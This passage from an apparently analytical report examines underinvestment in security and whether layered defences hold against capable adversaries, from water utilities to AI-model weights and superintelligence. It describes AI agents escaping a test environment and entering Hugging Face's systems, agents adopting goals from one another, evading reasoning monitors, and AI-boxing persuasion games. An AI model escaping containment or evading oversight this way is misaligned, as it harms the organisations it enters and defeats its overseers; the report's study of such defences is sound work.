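where p is the chance of an attack starting at home and q the chance of catching one from any given neighbour. With the airlines' figures and nine unprotected neighbours, the value of one's own protection falls from 100 to about 13. The encouraging side is that care can spread too. Once enough members protect themselves, the rest have a reason to follow, so persuading a few large ones may be enough.

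Some of the best evidence of underinvestment comes from car theft. Kunreuther and Heal cite Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's study of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each transmitter deters thefts across the city. In high-crime areas, one more transmitter benefited society by up to 15 times its cost, but the buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

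Free riding can also weaken redundancy inside an organisation. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that adding people to a task can make it less reliable because each relies on the others. For example, one inspector working alone might catch 90% of faults, while two who rely on each other might catch 60% each and only 84% between them.

### Benefits that nobody can see

Buyers usually cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. Ross Anderson argued this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), drawing on George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. A hospital comparing two infusion pumps can see their prices and features but not how many flaws their software has. A manufacturer that spends more on security has to charge more for something its customers cannot check, so it may lose sales to one that spent nothing.

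Operators also have trouble judging their own defences. In the worked example, a manager who buys the defence has a 97.5% chance of seeing no breach, and one who refuses has a 95% chance, so both will probably believe that they chose correctly. Before 2000, governments and companies spent a few hundred billion dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong when the date changed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary.

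### Small water utilities

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) reports that attacks in recent years forced dozens of American water utilities to take systems offline, work by hand or suspend billing. The sector still spends little on security. GAO's audit for Congress, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), says utilities put legally required clean-water standards ahead of cybersecurity improvements, which are voluntary. Spending more usually means raising water bills, and Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap* says this depends on local political will. Small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, each covering several jobs, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026).

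In March 2023, the EPA tried to make security checks compulsory without a new law. States already audit drinking water systems through sanitary surveys, and the EPA announced that existing rules required states to examine the security of operational technology as part of them. Three states and two water associations sued. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023) cited the litigation and encouraged states to carry out the checks voluntarily.

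MeriTalk reported that opponents said the requirement would cost too much and that customers would pay for it. Water associations also argued that the surveys would be ineffective and would burden both utilities and states, according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). The American Water Works Association, one of the litigants, said it still wanted strong security measures but that the surveys were "not the right tool for the job" (AWWA, 2023).

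The associations had a point, since someone who inspects wells and chlorine levels may know little about industrial computers. But the July 2026 attackers reached controllers that were directly connected to the internet, and an inspector with no technical training could at least have asked whether a utility had any such controllers.

Lack of money does not fully explain why operators skip these defences. The EPA helped 277 water systems remove 350 weaknesses in 2025, and one of its senior officials said that many improvements are free or cheap, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*. Small utilities may instead lack an employee with the time and knowledge to make these improvements.

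### Volunteer software maintainers

Volunteers who maintain open-source software fix its flaws, but nearly all the benefit goes to users. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, 2024) estimates that the most widely used open-source programs would cost about $4 billion to write once, and about $8.8 trillion if every company that uses them had to write its own.

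In Varian's total-effort case, the user with the most to gain would pay for the work. This happens with Linux, which large technology companies pay engineers to improve. It happens less with small components used in thousands of products, because no single company has much to gain and each can hope that another will pay. OpenSSL encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's secure websites, yet before 2014 it received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL. Within weeks, a group of large technology companies that could have afforded to help years earlier had pledged several million dollars to support such projects.

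A capable adversary can also exploit a maintainer's exhaustion. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of Linux. A contributor had planted it after about two years of winning the trust of the unpaid maintainer, who had said publicly that he was struggling to keep up.

AI has added to maintainers' work, and they are far behind on the flaws that Project Glasswing reported to them. Whoever runs a search for flaws chooses how many reports to send, but the maintainers have to deal with them, so the searcher has little reason to stop sending them.

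### AI developers in competition

AI developers have far more money than water utilities or volunteers, but safety measures reduce their models' performance, delay releases or drive away customers. The filters against dangerous requests that Anthropic tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) required about 24% more computing power and made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. A later version needed much less computing power. Another month of testing may hurt a developer's business more than the extra computing or the refusals if a competitor releases its own model in the meantime.

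Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams building AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses how much care to take, teams that take less care work faster, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams. It can also grow when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to take less care.

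Some companies have openly planned for this pressure. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce publicly that it was relaxing them. One company can defend such a clause, since its restraint may achieve little if others show none. But if every developer had one, the least careful could lower the standard for all, much like Varian's weakest link.

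Competition discourages some safety measures but can encourage others. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, describes doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a barrier to adoption. A developer can therefore win customers by making its agents harder to hijack. Safeguards against biological weapons mostly protect people who are not customers, so developers have less commercial reason to add them. Several developers added such safeguards in 2025 anyway, which suggests that reputation, conscience or the expectation of future laws also matters.

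### The resilience funding gap

Developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create and have limited incentive to pay for society's defences, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues. The table lists the main commitments in the report's February 2026 edition, with two figures for comparison.

| Funder or investment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | A "societal resilience" fund, covering for example watermarks for AI-generated media and public education |
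| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Small grants for protecting societal systems |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion (pledged) | Several causes, including technical solutions to AI resilience |
| *Comparison:* private investment in generative AI, 2024 | $33.9 billion | |
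| *Comparison:* Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project | $500 billion over four years (pledged) | |

Apart from the foundation's pledge, these commitments total roughly $67 million, or about 0.2% of one year's private investment in generative AI. Most of that money is for education and economic research rather than protecting infrastructure such as water plants. The foundation's $25 billion pledge is several hundred times larger than the other commitments combined, but it also covers causes other than resilience. The size of the gap therefore depends mainly on how the foundation divides the money and how fast it spends it.

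The comparison also leaves out ordinary budgets. A hospital that buys a generator or a bank that hires a red team is paying for resilience, even if nobody labels it as AI spending. The figures show that little money is dedicated to preparing for AI, but they don't measure society's total spending on protection.

### What each remedy would change

Policymakers can try to close the gap between private and social benefit in several ways. The next table applies five of them to the utility with the $2 million defence.

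| Remedy | What it changes for the utility | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The utility complies if it expects refusal to cost more than $1.75 million in fines | Nobody enforces the rule, or it requires the wrong thing |
| Liability | The expected saving rises from $0.25 million to as much as $5 million | The utility cannot pay, or nobody can prove the cause |
| Insurance | The premium falls by about $0.25 million | The policy covers the utility's losses, not society's |
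| Subsidy | A grant of $1.75 million lets the utility break even | The utility has no staff to do the work |
| Audit | Nothing directly, but others learn whether the defence exists | The auditor wants to keep the client happy |

### Mandates

In 2026, New York adopted its own rules requiring drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to review their weaknesses every year, report attacks within 24 hours and begin fixing any weakness within 120 days of finding it, according to Mondaq's *New York’s New Water Systems And Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*. Nationally, about 80% of community water systems are below that threshold, but they serve only about 8% of the population. The threshold therefore protects most people at a reasonable cost, but it would exempt a town like Braham, which has fewer than 2,000 residents.

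The New York rules are too new to have a record, but inspectors have found many violations of an older federal law. Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act requires larger water systems to assess their risks, including cyberattack, and to prepare an emergency plan. According to the Aspen Institute, the EPA found violations at more than 70% of the systems it inspected. Those systems may not be typical, but a legal duty evidently achieves little if utilities do not expect anyone to check.

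The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main burden on manufacturers instead. From December 2027, companies that sell products with digital components in the EU must design them securely, fix flaws and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Their duty to report flaws that attackers are using starts earlier, in September 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

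It makes sense to put the duty on manufacturers, because a manufacturer can remove a flaw once, while thousands of utilities would each have to work around it. The duty also helps buyers who cannot judge security, although the makers of most products are allowed to assess their own compliance. The Act exempts volunteers who do not sell their software, but companies that build volunteers' code into their products must still check it and report any flaws to the maintainers. Maintainers could receive money and finished patches as a result, or only more reports. Most controllers already installed in water plants will remain as they are.

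### Liability

Making operators pay for all the harm they cause would remove the externality, provided that they could pay. If the utility in the example were liable for all the harm but would go bankrupt after paying $40 million, the defence would save it at most 2.5% of $40 million, or $1 million, so it would still decline to spend $2 million on the defence. It would need to have at least $80 million to lose for the defence to be worthwhile.

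The right form of liability depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Varian finds that where security depends on total effort, it works well to make the party that can prevent failure most cheaply liable for everyone's losses. This rule fails where security depends on the weakest member, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care. In that case, a court should set a standard of due care and penalise only those who fall below it.

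Contracts often limit what a supplier owes. Delta Air Lines said the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 had cost it about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract capped liability at less than $10 million. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a new directive that makes software makers liable for injuries and certain other losses that defective products cause to individuals. The directive does not cover losses to businesses, so a company in Delta's position would still have to rely on its contract or national law.

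### Insurance

Insurers can encourage security by charging careful clients less, but they have reason to do so only when that care reduces losses they would have to pay for. Kunreuther and Heal point out that an insurer normally covers damage to its own clients, whoever caused it. It therefore has no reason to reward a client for protecting other people. A single insurer that covered everyone would have that reason, because it would pay for all the damage.

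Insurance has a mixed record of improving operators' security. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require a second proof of identity at login, which is an improvement. But *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), by Jamie MacColl and colleagues at the British defence institute RUSI, found that insurance had done little overall to improve security practice. Insurers also avoid the largest risks. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Such attacks are close to this report's definition of catastrophe, so insurance is least likely to help with the most serious harms.

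### Subsidy

Grants and free services help with the cost, but small operators may not have time to use them. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit, offered water utilities free training and a free coach, and hoped to enrol up to 200. The institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that 113 expressed interest, 72 began and 43 finished. When asked what might stop them from applying the training, participants most often named a lack of security staff, followed closely by a lack of money. Most respondents were motivated enough to take part, so other utilities may be even more stretched. The institute concludes that free material is not enough and that utilities need practical help.

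Grant sizes also vary widely. After the July attacks, New York awarded more than $9 million to 153 local projects (Heyward, 2026, *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks*). That is about $59,000 each, enough for a new gateway and some expert help. According to the EPA, a federal programme gives $11.75 million to ten projects, but only at midsize and large systems, and the money is for extreme weather as well as cyberattacks.

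Two senators have proposed an additional $300 million a year for water cybersecurity, according to Farmington Voice's *Lawmakers Push New Funding After Cyberattacks on Water Utilities*. Split equally, that is less than $1,800 a year for each of the country's 170,000 water and wastewater systems. Sharing specialists among many utilities would probably achieve more than splitting the money this way. One such effort, the Water Watch Center, offers direct help to utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people.

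### Audits

There is unusually strong evidence that the quality of an audit depends on the auditor's independence. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck a sample of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

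The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is closer to the old Gujarat system. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have an agreed standard to audit against. Auditors with good access could still find serious problems, but their reports would deserve more trust if someone other than the audited company chose and paid them.

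### When skipping a defence is sensible

Operators sometimes refuse security measures because they are not worth the effort. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ordinary users are often right to ignore security advice. If every American internet user spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the lost time would be worth about a hundred times the total losses from phishing. His argument applies better to frequent, small losses than to rare disasters, which may be missing from the loss figures because they have not happened yet.

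A small town also has other uses for its money. Replacing lead pipes prevents harm that is certain and already happening, while a cyberattack on any particular plant is unlikely. Of 1,062 drinking water systems evaluated for the EPA, 97 had critical or high-risk weaknesses, according to The Driller. These were mostly larger systems, so the result is weak evidence about small towns. Even among the systems with these weaknesses, few will suffer a serious attack in a given year. A council that fixes the pipes first and takes its controllers off the internet, which costs almost nothing, may be making a good decision.

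Compulsory rules can also draw effort away from security. For years, many organisations made employees change passwords every few months because auditors expected it. People responded with small, predictable changes, and in 2017 the US standards agency NIST advised against requiring regular password changes. The retailer Target passed an audit under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing the details of 40 million cards from its systems.

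The American electricity industry's first compulsory cybersecurity standards applied only to equipment that companies had identified as critical, so a company that identified none had almost nothing to protect under the rules. In 2009, the industry's standards body reported that only 29% of the companies that owned or operated power stations had identified any critical equipment. Regulators later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria.

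AWWA (2026) asks Congress to consider a similar arrangement for water, in which an independent body writes minimum requirements and the EPA oversees it. People who run water systems know which rules would be useless, but they also have an interest in keeping the rules cheap. One way to limit both problems is to require a result instead of a procedure. A regulator could ask each utility to show once a year that its staff can deliver safe water for a day with the controllers switched off. A utility couldn't pass that test with paperwork, and it could choose the cheapest way to prepare.

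## Do layered defences hold against a capable adversary?

A utility that can supply safe water with its controllers switched off is ready for many accidents and some attacks. A capable adversary is harder to defend against because it can search for gaps that accidents would seldom expose, and it can use AI to automate slow, tedious work. It may already hold a trusted position inside the organisation. If it is far more intelligent than people, it may also use methods that nobody has thought to block. Defenders have partial answers to these problems, which work much better against criminals than against leading states, but there is little reason to rely on them against a superintelligence.

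The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence to prevent accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, though it considers them insufficient for more complex risks to society as a whole. It compares this approach to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together prevent many infections although none of them works perfectly. But a virus, although it evolves, cannot study a hospital's defences and choose to attack where they are weakest, as a capable adversary can.

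### Searching for the gap

An operator's record shows how well its defences handled the attacks that people happened to try. Suppose a network has five routes into it. Attacks succeed 1% of the time on four of them and 30% of the time on the fifth, which only 2% of past attackers used. The recorded success rate is about 1.6%, but an adversary who finds the fifth route has a 30% chance of getting in. If the operator halves the risk on the four familiar routes, the recorded rate falls to about 1.1%, but that adversary's chance stays at 30%.

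In general, let pᵢ be the chance of success on route i, and wᵢ the share of past attacks that used it. The operator's record shows the average

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

while an adversary who knows all the routes can obtain the largest of the p values. Progress on the average may therefore do little for the worst case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress on the worst-case robustness of AI models as slow, even though developers have made their safeguards more difficult to bypass.

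Dung and Mai compared AI safety techniques by the conditions under which each might fail. Layered techniques with different weaknesses are unlikely to fail together by chance, but an adversary that knows those weaknesses can try to exploit them in the same attack.

A capable adversary can usually choose among many routes of attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), examines how someone might steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The study lists 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strong defences against one kind do not make up for weak defences against another. A developer could guard its main copy well and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. The study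 also notes that the most advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years, so records of past attacks omit many of the most sophisticated ones.

The defender's main advantage is that a break-in usually takes many steps and a single alarm may be enough to stop it. If each of 20 steps has an independent 10% chance of alerting someone, the intruder has a 12% chance of finishing unnoticed. But if the intruder is careful enough to reduce the chance of an alert to 1% per step, its chance of finishing unnoticed rises to 82%.

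AI intruders can take many actions, which gives defenders many chances to detect them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's log of their actions had more than 17,000 entries. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one alarm would still be about 82%.

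The assumption of independence is optimistic here too, because one blind spot in the monitoring could hide thousands of similar actions. The agents had also spread to several internal systems over a weekend before Hugging Face contained them. Detection works well against an impatient attacker, but much less well against an intelligence service willing to take a few quiet steps a month.

### Cheap patience

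Many defences do not stop an attacker outright but make the attack slow or tedious. An attacker who cares about money will go ahead only if

P × V > C

where P is the chance of success, V the value of succeeding and C the cost of trying. Friction raises C, while a hard barrier reduces P to zero for the attack it rules out. AI lowers C, so it weakens friction most.

Suppose a defence adds 200 hours of skilled work to the theft of data worth $15,000. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $20,000, so a criminal has no financial reason to attempt the theft. If an AI system does the same work for $1,000, the theft becomes profitable, and the criminal can repeat it against other companies with the same defence.

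Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, warned that defences which rely mainly on friction may become considerably weaker, while hard barriers remain important. They reported that Anthropic's model wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. It turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. OpenAI's later run, which produced working Linux exploits at an average cost of $1,279 each, supports the same conclusion.

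Leading states could already spread the cost of an exploit across many targets. RAND gives the example of an exploit that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A criminal might need to recover that sum from one victim, but a state that uses the exploit against 50 targets pays $10,000 for each. Estimates of what it costs to break into a system can therefore make the system look safer from states than it is.

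Layers of friction and hard barriers together can still work. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's defence in depth. The model did succeed in attacks where it started with an ordinary account on the machine. Developers have built stronger models since that result in April 2026, so it would be risky to assume that the kernel's defences would still hold.

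Defenders can also use AI for tedious work such as reading logs and checking settings. Hugging Face used AI to pick out the signals that revealed the July intrusion, and then to reconstruct it in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. A defender can avoid this problem fairly cheaply by choosing and testing such a model in advance, but a small utility is unlikely to have done so.

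Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but defenders now rely on them. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, described an optimistic possibility, that defenders have a huge but finite pool of flaws to fix, and a pessimistic one, that each new model will reveal kinds of flaw nobody had imagined. A single head start for defenders would be enough only in the first case.

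### What hard barriers assume

*Uphold voluntarism digital defense* makes an optimistic case for hard barriers. Enough force can break any physical wall, but near-perfect boundaries take few resources to build in software. Encryption is the clearest example. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the key, so extra time or cheap labour would not help an attacker much.

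Every such barrier rests on assumptions, however, and a capable adversary will attack those instead. The table gives the main ones.

| Barrier | What it rules out | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Reading data by trying every key | The key stays secret, nobody finds a mathematical shortcut, and the program applies the method correctly |
| Memory-safe language | Most memory errors | The code stays within the language's safety rules |
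| Mathematical proof | Any behaviour that breaks the program's specification | The specification covers the harm, and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes |
| Physical disconnection | Commands sent over a network | No forgotten connection exists, and nobody brings in malicious software |
| Key switch on a controller | Remote changes to its program | Staff leave the switch in the right position, and the hardware enforces it |

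These assumptions do fail. Mythos Preview found weaknesses in some of the most widely used encryption software, all caused by programming mistakes rather than flaws in the underlying mathematics. It also found a memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' software separate on shared machines. The program is written in a memory-safe language, but keeping customers separate requires parts of it to control the hardware directly, outside the language's safety rules. The model could not turn the error into a working exploit, but could probably have used it to crash the machine.

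Hardware flaws can also undermine a proof that software is secure. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, design weaknesses in common processors that could leak data across boundaries that software relied on. A proof that assumed no such leaks would still have been mathematically valid, but it would not have protected the data. Disconnecting systems from the internet has also failed to protect them. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no direct internet connection.

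The same defence can therefore be a hard barrier to an attacker with one flaw and only friction to an attacker with two. Carlini and colleagues list a technique that hides where the kernel keeps its code and data in memory as a hard barrier. Mythos Preview got past that technique in some of its exploits by using an additional flaw.

Hard barriers still have an advantage over friction. An attacker gains nothing by repeating an attack that a barrier rules out, and the operator can write down the assumptions the barrier depends on and have a red team test each one. Checking whether a pumping station has a forgotten modem is much easier than predicting how long an unknown adversary will keep trying.

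### Attackers who are already trusted

Layers designed to stop external attacks do little against someone who already has access. The attacker may be a dishonest employee, a supplier, or an outsider who has earned trust over time, like the contributor who planted the back door in XZ Utils. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats, but generally agreed that insiders were a serious one.

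Operators can reduce the danger by giving fewer people access and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Suppose 1,000 people can copy a model's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal or having a hijacked account. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 63%. With 20 people, it is about 2%. If copying also requires approval from two of those 20, the thief needs two compromised people, and the chance of that is about one in 5,000. The risk is higher if the same intelligence service recruits or blackmails several of them.

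The two-person rule looks inexpensive, but restricting access can slow research. Some of RAND's experts thought a model could not be secure unless access was cut to a few tens of people. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. The study suggests a compromise in which most staff use the weights through software that prevents copying.

AI agents raise the same problem because developers and other companies give them passwords, code and permission to act. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second person, since whatever leads one copy to approve a harmful action may lead the other to do the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents in the July incident adopted goals from one another, while others refused to take part. The refusals are encouraging, but nobody should rely on them as a layer of defence.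 For sensitive actions, the second approval should come from a person or at least from a differently built system.

### When delay is worth having

The security consultant Winn Schwartau reduced the value of delay to a simple rule in *Time Based Security* (1999). A system is secure if

P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D how long the defender takes to detect the attack and R how long the response takes.

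Model weights suit this approach because the files are so large. Suppose they fill two terabytes, and the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the building. Copying them over the network would take about 23 days, however skilled the thief is. A developer that needs a week to notice the theft and a day to stop it would have plenty of time, provided the thief cannot walk out with a disk. RAND includes such limits in its stricter security measures. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would achieve little and seriously hamper legitimate use.

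The July incident shows how easily a defender can waste the time between a warning and an attack. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know the full significance of those signs, and testing resumed. Six weeks would have been plenty of time if the warning had reached someone with the authority to stop the tests and the knowledge to see why that was necessary.

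OpenAI also had not applied its usual monitoring to those tests, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the incident, knowing what had happened. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Rules like this will matter more as AI makes attacks faster. If P falls from five days to five hours, a defender who takes a day to respond gets no benefit from the delay.

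### Criminals and leading states

The protection these defences give depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and described a security level for each. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added measure | Independent layers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login | Not specified |
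| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Software that limits copying of the weights | Two |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use by customers | Eight |

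Layered defences work best against criminals. Most want money and can choose among many victims, so even defences that only slow them down can send them elsewhere. The measures up to Security Level 3 are demanding, but they largely use existing technology. But AI is making criminals more dangerous. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects it to strengthen attackers with fewer resources, so stopping a criminal group could soon take measures designed to stop a state.

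Layered defences can make attacks by leading states harder and stop some of them, but operators should not expect them to stop an attack that a state badly wants to succeed. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was unachievable and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The eight required layers also protect less than their number suggests unless they fail independently. In the earlier beta-factor example, eight layers that shared a tenth of their failures would let through almost as many attacks as four.

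The ratings rest on interviews with 32 experts rather than on experiments, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Much of the relevant evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 measures and aims for protection against leading states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to prepare. But rivals also want research ideas, which securing the model weights would not protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that these ideas are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a thief can learn some of them from a brief conversation.

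These levels don't apply directly to a water plant. A thief has to find the weights and get an enormous file out of a few guarded buildings, whereas a saboteur only has to interrupt a service at one of many sites. Few utilities could afford SL4 anyway. If a state is determined to get in, the utility's best protection is probably its ability to respond afterwards, such as by running the pumps by hand.

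### AI systems of about today's ability

Today's AI systems can defeat a defence that looks sound on paper, but not every defence. The agents in the July incident used previously unknown flaws to get past OpenAI's isolation and then entered Hugging Face's network. They did not stay hidden there, and Hugging Face removed them.

OpenAI later tested how often models attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of task. It found that ordinary safeguards, namely the instructions and software it uses with ChatGPT, could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. However, even rare failures can add up over millions of runs.

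For now, layered defences seem good enough to contain many incidents when developers use all the layers and somebody responds to the alarms. This may not last. OpenAI warns that its newer Astra models may have critical cyber capabilities, and AISI's tests suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. The evidence from July also concerns agents that were trying to solve their assigned test and made little sustained effort to avoid notice. An equally capable AI system would be harder to catch if it were deliberately hiding or if a state were directing it.

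### Superintelligence

A superintelligence would be far better than any person at nearly every intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that losing control would be the default outcome of building one (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Their chapter about a conflict with such a system is titled "We'd Lose".

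Their objection to layered defences is that people can block only the methods they know about. Yudkowsky has used the example of showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the tenth century. That person could study every part and still not expect cold air to come out, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. Similarly, a superintelligence might use facts about computers, biology or people that its guards have not discovered, so they could inspect its plan and see nothing wrong.

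Isolation could be a defence, since an AI system cannot attack what it cannot reach. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete would make an AI safe, but it would also make the AI useless, and they do not expect developers to do it. A model that answers customers must be connected to them, and even a model that only advises its developers can influence what they do. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five text conversations and persuaded three of the people guarding it to let it out. Those were games with volunteers, so they prove little about trained guards, but they cast doubt on human judgement as a hard barrier.

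The most hopeful argument for layered defences is that even a superintelligence would have to obey physics and mathematics. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* suggests that safeguards based on those limits might deny, delay and expose its actions, though without guaranteeing perfect containment. The aim is to make harmful actions harder and give people time to observe the system and respond.

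*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper with similar hopes and distinguishes two places to stop a superintelligence. Developers can try to confine it where it runs, or the rest of society can try to stop it when it tries to do harm. Protecting society would be especially valuable because it could work even if a careless developer let the system out. But according to the essay, the gap in ability might be as large as the one between medieval knights and an army with nuclear weapons, though this is not certain. Defenders could then be guarding against the wrong thing, like knights trying to limit access to horses and swords.

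Nobody can settle by experiment whether layered defences would hold against a superintelligence until one exists. A reviewer in Lawfare considers the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody has established that a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That is a fair criticism of the authors' confidence, but it doesn't show that layered defences would work. People who propose relying on them need evidence that they would hold against such an opponent, and they have none.

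Physical limits also give less protection than they seem to, because a superintelligence might get around them by using people. It could not try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible encryption keys, but it might trick an employee into revealing the right one. It might also hire people to build a factory that it could not build overnight. The defences would have to work across power grids, laboratories, hospitals and government offices, many of which still have weaknesses that ordinary criminals exploit.

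Layered defences would be most useful against earlier systems that are only somewhat more capable than the people and software watching them. Such a system might make mistakes and set off an alarm, giving its developer a chance to shut it down. This requires the developer to still control every computer the system runs on. Once copies are running elsewhere, people may learn from an alarm what is happening but have no way to stop it.

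## Which AI harms do these defences leave uncovered?

Hardening, red-teaming and redundancy can fail because an attacker overcomes them. They can also work as intended and still not prevent a harm that involves no break-in or breakdown. The table rates them against seven kinds of harm, based on judgement rather than measurement. "Substantial" means that a defence would prevent much of the harm if operators used it well, and "none" means that it would do little to prevent it.

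| Harm | Hardening | Red-teaming | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Substantial: closes easy routes and contains intruders | Partial: finds some routes in, not all | Substantial: manual operation and offline backups |
| Biological attack | Partial: DNA screening has gaps, and few buildings have clean air | Partial: improves the screening software | Partial: masks help at once, vaccines come late |
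| Fraud | Partial: login checks stop some account theft | Partial: staged scams show which procedures fail | Partial: a second channel can expose a false request |
| Mass persuasion | Partial: platforms can block fake accounts, but not lawful argument | Partial: tests what a model will write, not what voters will believe | Partial: independent news sources help those who use them |
| Failure of AI inside infrastructure | Partial: limits what the AI can control | Partial: finds common faults, misses rare ones | Substantial, while staff can still do the work |
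| Abuse by a system's rightful controller | None: the controller holds the keys | None: the controller decides what to test | Partial: a second person may refuse |
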